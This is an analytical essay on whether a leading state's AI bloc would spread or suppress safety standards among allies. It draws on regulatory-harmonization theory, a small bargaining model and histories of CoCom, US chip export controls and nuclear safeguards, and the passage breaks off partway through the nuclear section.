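# Whether an AI bloc led by one great power would spread or suppress safety standards among its members

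## How a leading state can spread or suppress its allies' rules

When states share technology, markets or military protection, one of them often has something the others cannot easily get elsewhere, which gives it a say in rules they would otherwise write for themselves. It can press its allies to adopt a rule that prevents accidents or crime, or to drop one. Two groups of states have now begun to form around artificial intelligence. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) dates from July 2026 and works under Chinese leadership. If one great power leads such a group, will safety standards spread among the members or disappear?

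Older industries offer examples of leading states both spreading and suppressing rules. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering as a crime. Many others were reluctant to follow because bank secrecy earned them money. Washington pressed them anyway, and by 2001 almost every industrialized country agreed that it should be a crime. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) attributes the change to political pressure from the main financial centers.

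Japan is the opposite case, because it gave up a check of its own as part of a deal on access to the American market. On February 16, 2026 its transport ministry stopped requiring extra exhaust and noise tests of US-made passenger cars that already meet US standards, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Simplifies Import Procedures for U.S.-Made Vehicles*. The ministry was carrying out a July 2025 agreement that set the US tariff on Japanese cars at 15%, as MLex reported in *Japan creates fast-track approval for US-made cars under tariff pact* (2026). S&P Global (2025) counted Japan's stricter safety and emissions standards among the barriers to imports. The Office of the US Trade Representative had already objected, in a summary of an earlier Pacific trade pact, that Japan's "unique standards" imposed high costs on American carmakers. It is harder to say how much protection Japan lost, because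 the cars still have to meet American rules and some of the first companies to use the new scheme will be Japanese ones importing cars from their American factories. Toyota plans to import three models.

### The terms

A hegemon, or leading state, is the state in an alliance whose market, technology or protection the others cannot easily replace. By Simmons's stricter test, the United States was "hegemonic" in finance because it would have lost more by changing its own preferred rule than by trying to change everybody else's. Her figures from around 2000 show why: the US stock market made up nearly half of the world's stock market value, and some 85% of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that the power comes from goods that many buyers use, that add a lot of value and that have poor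 substitutes. They add that a hegemon gets more out of such goods by combining threats, for instance by threatening to cut off both dollar payments and advanced chips if the target defies it on either.

A bloc is a group of states that gives its members access to technology or markets on terms that the leading state largely sets.

A safety standard is a rule or test meant to stop a technology from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, such as a test of whether an AI model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A security standard is a rule meant to keep a technology away from rivals, thieves or spies, such as a requirement to guard the model's files against theft. A leading state may care a great deal about one and very little about the other. The United States was spreading a security standard when it pressed European firms to stop buying telecommunications equipment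 from the Chinese company Huawei, an example that Clayton and colleagues analyze.

Official names are a poor guide to which kind of rule is at stake. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) describes this as a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". Yet the center kept an interest in biological and chemical weapons, a form of misuse and therefore a safety concern. It also received a different kind of task, which was to argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

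A leading state exports a standard when members adopt a rule because the leader requires it, rewards it or sets the example. It suppresses one when members drop, weaken, delay or never write a rule because of the leader's pressure or example. Suppression is harder to prove. A rule that nobody wrote leaves almost no trace, and even a visible retreat can have several causes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists two signs of a general turn toward innovation: Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Union scaled back its planned directive on liability for AI. American influence could explain either change, but so could Britain's or the EU's own reasons. The Japanese case is clearer because the change carries out a commitment to Washington.

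Crowding out suppresses members' rules without pressure, because members rely on the leader's checks and do not build their own. *Japan to streamline safety approval for US-built vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) describes how Japanese officials will now approve American-built cars by assessing US compliance documents. That arrangement resulted from pressure, so it is not itself crowding out, but crowding out would end in a similar arrangement. A ministry that relies on another country's documents for long enough may stop funding the engineers who could check them.

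In AI, the officials to watch are those at the AI safety institutes (whatever they are now called), the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. These officials could act in three ways.

If the institutes converge, they will share test methods, run tests together and reach similar judgments about the same model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that their international network has already carried out joint testing and published areas of consensus on how to run automated evaluations. Agreeing on methods does not yet mean they agree on whether a given model is safe enough.

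If allied governments defer to the United States, they will wait for its verdict and accept it, much as Japan's ministry accepts American car documents. An institute might still run its own tests, but no decision would depend on them.

Divergence would mean that an allied institute reached its own conclusion and its government acted on it, for example by delaying or restricting a model that the leading state had cleared. Publishing a worrying result would not be enough if the government then did nothing until Washington acted.

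### Three theories

Simmons, Oatley and Nabors, and Drezner all studied economic regulation, especially finance, and their accounts all start from unequal power between states. They disagree about what the powerful state wants and who can stop it.

Simmons begins with a dominant financial center that changes a rule for domestic reasons and will not reverse the change just because others dislike it. What happens next depends on whether other states have an incentive to copy the new rule and whether their failure to copy it hurts the dominant center. Each combination has its own route to common rules, which she illustrates with a case from finance.

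| | Divergence hurts the leader | Divergence hardly hurts the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Others want to copy** | Bank capital rules. The market pushes states to conform, and an international body supplies information and technical help. | Accounting rules for public share offerings. Companies conform one by one, and the international body mostly lends legitimacy. |
| **Others do not want to copy** | Money laundering. The leader applies political pressure, often through a body that monitors states and penalizes them. | Information sharing between securities regulators. Little harmonization is likely, since the leader has small reason to press for it. |

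The accounting case shows how little a leader may need to do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required any company listing its shares on an American exchange to use American accounting rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz complied, its 1993 profit of 615 million marks under German rules became a loss of 1.8 billion. Even so, other European firms adopted American or similar rules because they wanted American capital. Simmons admits that the bottom right-hand cell of her table fits the evidence worst. By the end of 1997, US regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements, far more cooperation than she expected. She concludes that she probably underestimated how much uncooperative foreign regulators harmed the United States.

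Her cases mostly concern rules that became stricter or spread further, but she means the framework to cover deregulation by the leading state too. If that state relaxes a safety rule, members that compete with it for investment may relax theirs, which is suppression by example. Others may keep the stricter rule. If this costs the leader's companies money, the leader has a motive to press those members to drop it, but a strict rule that costs the companies nothing will probably survive.

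Simmons also argues that a large market holds back a race to the bottom, because it does not need to match every small state that loosens its rules. This protects members only while the large market's own rules are worth keeping. Simmons acknowledges, as a weakness of her framework, that it is hard to predict how much the leader will be harmed when other states' rules differ from its own. This is especially hard for AI, and it matters because a leader that expects accidents abroad to harm its own citizens has much more reason to export safety standards than one that expects the harm to stay abroad.

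"Redistributive Cooperation", a 1998 article by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, gives a less flattering account of common rules. A 2012 blog post, *Redistributive Cooperation, Redux*, summarizes their argument as follows. Financial trouble in the United States leads to domestic demands for tighter regulation. Some of the new rules would put American firms at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so the government extends the rules abroad, using its financial power to shift part of the cost onto those rivals. The main case is the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital, which Simmons instead explains chiefly by the market's preference for well-regulated banks.

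In *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Oatley argues that the integration of world finance created no new market failure that called for common rules. In his view, governments wanted them mainly to avoid a fight with their own banks. He also warns that a common rule can leave everyone less safe than separate national rules would, because regulation always has unintended effects and needs frequent repair, while international agreements are slow to change. He proposes that governments agree on broad objectives, regulate at home and review one another's work. His warning also applies to AI, which changes faster than banking did, so a leading state could succeed in exporting a safety standard without making the bloc's members safer.

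Under this theory, a leader exports the rules that already burden its own companies. It has no such motive to export a safety rule it has not imposed at home, and it sees a member's stricter rule as an unjustified cost to American or Chinese firms. This last point goes beyond what Oatley and Nabors argue, but it fits the American complaint about Japanese cars well.

The theory can be too cynical. The blog post itself quotes the economist Dani Rodrik's objection that interests depend on ideas about who people are and how the world works. A leader that serves itself may also still do its allies some good. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites Stephen Krasner's 1991 argument that a hegemon can make possible an agreement that leaves nobody worse off, while choosing the one it prefers among all such agreements.

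Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) focuses on relations among the strongest states rather than on a single leader. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound summarizing the book, Drezner defines power by market size, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union, and calls agreement among the great powers "necessary and sufficient" for effective global rules. Whether they agree depends on adjustment costs, the burden each would bear in changing its existing rules. These costs are highest in old and immobile sectors such as land and labor, where interest groups cannot leave and so fight the changes. Frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, is a young field, so agreement should be easier now than after each power has built up its own body of law.

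Drezner (2005) argued in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* that when great powers disagree over rules, they compete for as many allies as possible, so that rules converge around several centers. On genetically modified crops, for example, the United States and the European Union kept opposing standards, and the rest of the world split between them. Applied to AI, this argument predicts similar rules within each bloc, different rules between blocs, and what Drezner calls "sham standards" at the global level. Kal Raustiala explains in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) that these are rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect.

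Drezner's study of medicines comes closest to suppression. In 2001 poorer countries and campaigning groups won a declaration that allowed exceptions to drug patents to protect public health. The United States then narrowed the exception by signing bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent terms. Weaker states had won the exception in a large forum, where they could outvote or block stronger ones, but they struggled to keep it when each negotiated alone with the United States. Ann Florini, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound (2007), wrote that he "badly overstates his case" by treating corporations, civil society and smaller states as having no real effect on regulation. Her objection is stronger for AI than it was for finance, because a few companies build the models and decide who may examine them.

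### An illustrative model

A small model shows when a member would give in. The numbers are invented and stand for no real country.

Suppose a member values access to the leader's technology at A and a rival supplier's technology at B. It values its own safety rule at v, and complying with the leader's standard would make it worse off by c. The leader makes one demand at a time and cuts off access if the member refuses.

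When the leader tries to export its standard, a member that adopts it keeps its access, worth A, but bears the burden of compliance, c, which leaves it with A − c. A member that refuses turns to the rival and gets B. The member keeps its own rule in either case, so v doesn't affect the choice. The leader's demand succeeds as long as B is less than A − c.

If the leader demands that the member drop its own rule, the member can comply and keep the leader's technology, worth A, or refuse and keep its rule, worth v, while using the rival's technology, worth B. It will comply as long as A is greater than B + v.

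With A = 10, v = 4 and c = 2, the thresholds are 8 for export and 6 for suppression. The member accepts both demands if the rival technology is worth 5 and refuses both if it is worth 9. If it is worth 7, the member accepts export, because losing 2 still leaves it with 8, but refuses suppression, because giving up a rule worth 4 would leave it with only 6.

In both cases, the leader's leverage is the loss the member would suffer from being cut off, A − B, which is 3 when the rival is worth 7. Clayton and colleagues build a much fuller model on the same constraint, in which a target complies only as long as complying is better for it than losing access. This leverage does not favor safety, because the harder the leader's technology is to replace, the more easily the leader can either spread a good rule or remove one.

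Suppression can also be easier than export. A member might find the leader's standard expensive (c = 5) and place little value on its own rule (v = 1). The threshold is then 5 for export and 9 for suppression. Facing the same rival worth 7, this member refuses to adopt the leader's standard but gives up its own rule when asked.

The leader can strengthen its threat by also threatening to withdraw market access or military protection. It can also make a member's alternatives less valuable. Clayton and colleagues point out that some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, so when American pressure kept Huawei out of one European network, Huawei's equipment became less attractive even to buyers the United States could not pressure. A member can improve its alternatives by keeping a second supplier or building its own technology.

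Crowding out lowers v. If the leader's tests already give a member most of the protection it wants, its own tests add little, so v might fall from 4 to 1. The threshold for suppression then rises from 6 to 9, and a member that refused to drop its rule with a rival worth 7 would now agree. Years of relying on the leader's tests can therefore make a member more likely to drop its own rule if the leader later demands it.

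In this model, Simmons's willing copiers are members for whom c is negative, because the new rule brings them business. Drezner's agreement among great powers removes the escape that B represents, because a member bears c with either supplier if the rival insists on the same standard. Oatley and Nabors explain which demand the leader chooses to make, which the model takes as given.

The model leaves out domestic politics by treating the member as a single actor with one set of values. A car exporter might put A at 15 and v at zero. If the government listens mainly to the exporter, it drops the rule, even though the country as a whole would have done better to refuse. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) similarly faults an established account of the leverage of "hub" states for explaining a target's response by its place in a network and ignoring what happens inside the target. In finance,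 *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) found that initiatives usually succeeded when one of three groups (regulators, the industry or great-power governments) strongly supported them and the other two acquiesced.

Uncertainty about the leader's threat can help the member. A leader that cuts off an ally also loses a customer, so the ally may doubt the threat. With the first set of numbers and a rival worth 5, a member that is certain of the threat complies, because complying is worth 10 and refusing is worth 9. But if the leader might be bluffing, refusal could leave the member with both the technology and the rule, worth 14 together. A member that weighs the average outcome then gives in only if it thinks the chance of being cut off is above 80%. Uncertainty about v works against the rule instead, because the benefit of a safety test consists largely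 of accidents that do not happen, and ministers can easily undervalue it.

Last, the model leaves out harm to third parties. The value v covers only the rule's benefit to the member that has it, but a test that finds a dangerous fault in a widely used AI model protects people in every country where that AI model runs. Suppose the rule is worth 4 to the member and another 6 to its neighbors. If the rival is worth 5 and the threat is certain, the member gains 1 by dropping the rule, while the neighbors, who have no say in the decision, lose 6.

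## Western export controls, from CoCom to AI chips

A leading state that wants to keep a technology from a rival depends heavily on its allies' rules. If the Soviet Union could not buy a machine tool in Ohio but could buy an equivalent one in West Germany, the American ban cost an American company a sale and did little else. Simmons's framework predicts that a leader will apply political pressure in this situation, because it is hurt when its allies' rules differ from its own and they have little wish to copy a rule that loses them customers. The United States has applied that pressure since 1949, first over trade with the Soviet bloc and now mainly over trade with China.

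### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on January 1, 1950 with seven members. It grew to seventeen, made up of the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them, and the US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted whether they had ever put their understanding in writing. They also kept it quiet, because publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw by stirring up opposition at home or showing that the controls conflicted with national law.

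CoCom's members kept three secret lists. One covered weapons, another nuclear materials and equipment, and the third "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Dual-use goods caused most of the arguments. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976. The United States published its own list and marked the items that it controlled alone, so anyone could infer what was on the secret lists by removing those items.

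A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government, which could take the request to the committee's weekly meeting. All members had to agree, so each had a veto. The United States used its veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2023). Most requests still succeeded. In 1977, the committee rejected only 31 of 1,087 cases, and the United States had objected in 30 of those 31.

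CoCom had no power to punish violations, so each member policed its own companies under its own laws. American executives widely believed that some members hardly tried. A government could also approve a sale over the committee's objections by declaring a national interest, though this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, governments simply did not bring an awkward sale to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

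### What the United States could withhold

At first, Washington's main means of pressure on its allies was aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed the United States to stop aid to any country that sold restricted goods to Communist states, but it never did so. The president could waive the penalty, and American consent to an exception in CoCom gave him grounds to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether officials had wanted to avoid a quarrel. By 1955 the threat was much weaker, because aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with the East had risen to about $2.5 billion.

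Re-export licences lasted longer. American law still applied to American goods and technology after their sale, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American component to Poland had to apply to the US Commerce Department, as an American company would. Much French technology was of American origin. French officials complained that Washington could use licensing to hold up a French sale while American corporations exported similar goods from their European subsidiaries.

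Allies differed in how much they could resist American pressure. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop them from supplying the Soviet Union with large-diameter steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the matter to NATO because it knew Britain would block the ban in CoCom. West Germany, which was more exposed to American political pressure than the others, forced its companies to cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO directive. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

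Congress later tried to reward CoCom members and cooperating countries for meeting certain export control standards. A law directed the president to certify the countries that met them, after which most American goods could go to those countries without restriction. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that no president had certified any country by 1991.

### The pipeline and the propellers

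In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers could still build the pipeline's turbines under licence from General Electric, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts.

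The allies refused. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver, and a Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of a Texas company to honor its contract because the United States had no jurisdiction over it. Washington imposed penalties on several of the firms but lifted the sanctions in November, citing an agreement with the allies to study East–West trade together. European governments wanted the gas and the manufacturing jobs, and they noticed that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Their refusal also broke no promise to one another, since they had never agreed in CoCom to stop this trade.

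In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that needed no exception to CoCom's controls. American officials said the sale helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, although Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were in use. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed three years of trade and procurement sanctions on the companies.

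Japan and Norway gave way before those sanctions became law. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export control act in December 1987. Both had accepted the CoCom rule long before. Japan had copied the list into its own licensing rules, but its officials had not checked what Toshiba Machine was shipping. This comes close to mock compliance, the adoption of a foreign rule on paper without applying it. Washington was asking both countries to enforce controls they had already agreed to, and Toshiba had far more to lose in the American market than the roughly $17 million its subsidiary had earned from the first machines.

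### Power or leadership

The contrast fits the argument of Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the best-known study of CoCom. Mastanduno separates a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the enemy's whole economy. The allies supported economic warfare only briefly, around the Korean War, but kept up a strategic embargo for decades. American power cannot fully explain this, since the allies cut the embargo list from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954, when the United States was still far richer than any of them. Mastanduno attributes much of the variation in allied cooperation to American leadership. Allies cooperated more when Washington ran strict and consistent controls at home, and less when it sought favors for its own exporters.

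The United States sought many exceptions in the 1970s. CoCom approved about 7,200 between 1971 and 1978, and American exporters received 48% of them. In 1976 and 1977 the committee rejected 67 requests, none of them American. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the fairly innocent explanation that computers appeared often on the embargo list and the United States was the preferred or only supplier of many of them. European officials called it hypocrisy. They had another grievance over a computer for the Soviet news agency TASS. President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence in July 1978 and reversed the decision the following April. French officials criticized the original refusal too, although the contract eventually went to a French firm.

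CoCom recovered in the following decade. A 1987 National Academies report describes a 1985 meeting at which members agreed to review the lists continuously and drew attention to goods being diverted in transit. Several members then tightened their licensing and enforcement. This supports Mastanduno's argument, because American economic dominance was not growing at the time.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson had given a harsher account in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), in which the threat of losing aid mattered much more. The aid figures make this plausible for CoCom's first years, but aid cannot explain why the committee lasted almost four decades after trade with the East had overtaken it. Tor Egil Førland, a Norwegian historian, attacked Mastanduno's central distinction in a 1991 article. He argued that a product's use does not settle whether it is strategic, because imports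 of almost any kind can free workers and materials for the army. His objection has become harder to answer with AI chips, since the same processor can train a model for online shopping or for war.

### What Wassenaar left out

CoCom closed on March 31, 1994. Lipson (1999) attributes the closure to greater concern for economic competitiveness, a sense that the United States dominated the committee, and a fear that the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia.

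Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating states, including Russia. They agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each decides alone whether to license a sale, so members can no longer veto one another's exports. Changes to the lists still need everyone's consent, so Russia can block a control aimed at itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that difficulty reaching consensus has led some policymakers to favor smaller groups of like-minded states.

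### The foreign direct product rule

The United States recovered much of its lost veto through the foreign direct product rule, which it could apply without anyone's consent. The rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreigners make abroad.

1. Officials or companies ask how the item was made. It may qualify if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools.
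2. They then ask where the item is going, or to whom. Some versions of the rule name a country and others name companies. For advanced computing chips, the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* covers goods destined for "any location worldwide".
3. If the item meets both tests, it falls under American law even if it has never been in the United States. The seller may then need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.
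4. A seller that ignores the requirement risks fines, prosecution and the loss of American technology.

Reagan's 1982 order rested on much the same idea. It failed because European governments backed their companies and the companies could finish the work. Chipmakers cannot defy the rule in the same way, because they need American tools, software and maintenance to keep their factories running. When the Commerce Department applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

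The United States has also learned to offer allies exemptions. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it applied new versions of the rule to exports to Russia but exempted more than thirty countries that were adopting similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list, so Korean companies would have needed Washington's permission to ship some of their own products to Russia. Seoul promised matching controls and won an exemption within two weeks.

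That offer is hard to refuse. A government that turns it down does not protect its companies' sales, because those sales still need an American licence. If it agrees, it can at least issue the licences itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to more chipmaking equipment bound for China. The new equipment rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which already had controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

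### How the Netherlands and Japan came to control chipmaking tools

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other tools that chip factories need. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's best machines out of China after American lobbying that began in 2018.

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China without waiting for its allies. American toolmakers stood to lose Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors. Washington then sought similar restrictions from the Dutch and Japanese governments on their own companies, as Oatley and Nabors would expect. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on July 23, and the Netherlands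 began requiring them for some of ASML's less advanced machines on September 1. Neither government named China in its rules.

That October the United States claimed the right to license exports of certain older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch rule did not cover these machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government added them to its own list, partly to regain authority over its own company, so that ASML would apply for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington.

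### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate advanced chip exports to the whole world with a single rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the bureau would refuse licences by default, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced caps on the computing power they could import unless their data center operators obtained special authorization.

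The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The control applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless their developers had published them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists baseline security obligations that were to take effect for authorized data centers in January 2026.

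Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the bargain as access for those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". Most of the conditions concerned security, such as protecting computer systems, screening staff and preventing the diversion of chips. They did not require a data center to assess what a model could do before running it. The control on model weights still had some value for safety, because anyone who steals the weights can strip out a model's safeguards, and the bureau worried about malicious users as well as rival states.

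In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to comply with it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the announcement as coming "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". It is hard to say how much the allies influenced the decision, because American chip companies also wanted the rule dropped and had more influence with a new administration that wanted to sell American AI abroad.

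Washington then loosened the controls on China itself. From January 15, 2026, it reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 there case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include third-party testing in the United States. The tests check the hardware's performance, so that a stronger chip cannot be sold as a weaker one. Allies had given up sales to China at American request, and the United States was now easing the rules for its own sales there, as it had in the 1970s.

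The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule came in November 2026 and closed a gap that physical controls had left. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that it provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, do not count.

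"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster points out that an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centers that run as one.

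The bureau also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Singaporean cloud provider may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one, even though Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. French officials complained of a similar disadvantage from re-export licences in the 1970s. If a country tolerates evasion, the bureau threatens to restrict imports, add licence requirements or lower the country's standing in the American system.

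The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted its category for model weights. The bureau kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### The chip provisions in the defense bill

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to go further by adding three chip measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the bill.

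*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and would also restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Smuggling gives Congress a reason to require such monitoring. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing the company's chips reach China illegally.

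The MATCH Act matters most to allies because it would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

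### Did the allies want these rules anyway?

If the allies would have adopted the same controls on their own, the United States had very little influence on them. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s that they would restrict military exports with or without CoCom. Asked whether CoCom's absence would make a difference, Europeans and Japanese generally answered "yes, but not much". Some found American pressure convenient. Japan, for example, could cite the CoCom list to refuse if China pressed it to sell ships or aircraft of military value.

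These were impressions from interviews, and officials like to appear independent. Even so, the interviews support a distinction between weapons and dual-use goods, which are industrial goods with military uses. The allies had their own reasons to keep weapons from the Soviet Union, but the same research found that European governments would probably have relaxed controls on dual-use goods without CoCom. AI chips and the machines that make them are dual-use goods.

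American pressure also seems to have influenced more recent controls. It was probably not the only cause, since the Netherlands and Japan had their own security worries about China. But they acted months after Washington had restricted its own toolmakers, and the Dutch extended their list to machines that the United States had already claimed the right to license. The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline for partners to align is stronger evidence, because Congress would not need one if they already wanted the controls it seeks.

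The United States therefore did export standards, nearly all of them security standards. They determine who may have a machine, a chip or access to a data center. A company in Tokyo or Amsterdam that obtains its chips lawfully can train a dangerous model on them without breaking any of these rules. The controls may still improve safety somewhat by keeping powerful models from hostile users for a while. They did not require allies to give up their own safety rules.

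CoCom members once objected to how a buyer would run a technology. In the mid-1970s a West German company planned to build a $600 million nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain protested in January 1975 that the Soviet Union had never accepted on-site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing that supply. In March 1976 the West German government announced that the project would not go ahead, officially because of a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin. Many suspected that American objections were the real reason, and some believed the US government was protecting the reactor maker Westinghouse, which reportedly wanted the contract.

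## Nuclear safeguards and reactor safety

The inspections missing at Kaliningrad would have checked whether anyone was taking the plant's nuclear material for weapons, not whether the reactor might melt down. Governments have treated these as separate problems since the 1950s. The United States pressed its allies hard to accept safeguards, the checks against weapons use, and once put an alliance in doubt to stop a plant it considered too great a weapons risk even with inspections. It largely left reactor safety rules to each country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, works on both problems, but it allots about four times as much of its regular budget to verification as to safety and security.

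Nuclear safeguards, like safety standards, protect against misuse, but the member's own government is the one likely to misuse the technology. The United States also pressed for safeguards mainly for military security.

### What a safeguards inspection verifies

A nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium much as a bank keeps accounts of its cash. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. Cameras and tamper-evident seals cover the time between visits. The inspectors then work out whether anything is missing:

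material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA worries about the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms.

This works well at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count the large pieces of fuel, but less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and measures them with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, can use the same centrifuges to make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a government can hide the centrifuges in a small building. American policy has therefore concentrated on keeping these two kinds of plant out of other countries, with or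 without inspectors.

Inspectors who check only declared material can also miss a secret program, as they did in Iraq before 1991. To address this, the IAEA finalized the Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and ask for access to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association (2026) counts 144 states that have ratified such a protocol. South Korea's took effect in 2004. That year the government disclosed an experiment that ordinary inspections had not found, in which its scientists secretly used lasers in 2000 to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%.

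### American fuel and European inspectors

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and a 1954 law let the United States sign agreements to do so. Partners received research reactors and enriched uranium. In return, they promised to use both peacefully and to let American inspectors verify this. Few partners had nuclear rules of their own to give up, and no other Western country could sell enriched uranium in quantity. During the 1960s the United States transferred much of the inspection work to the IAEA.

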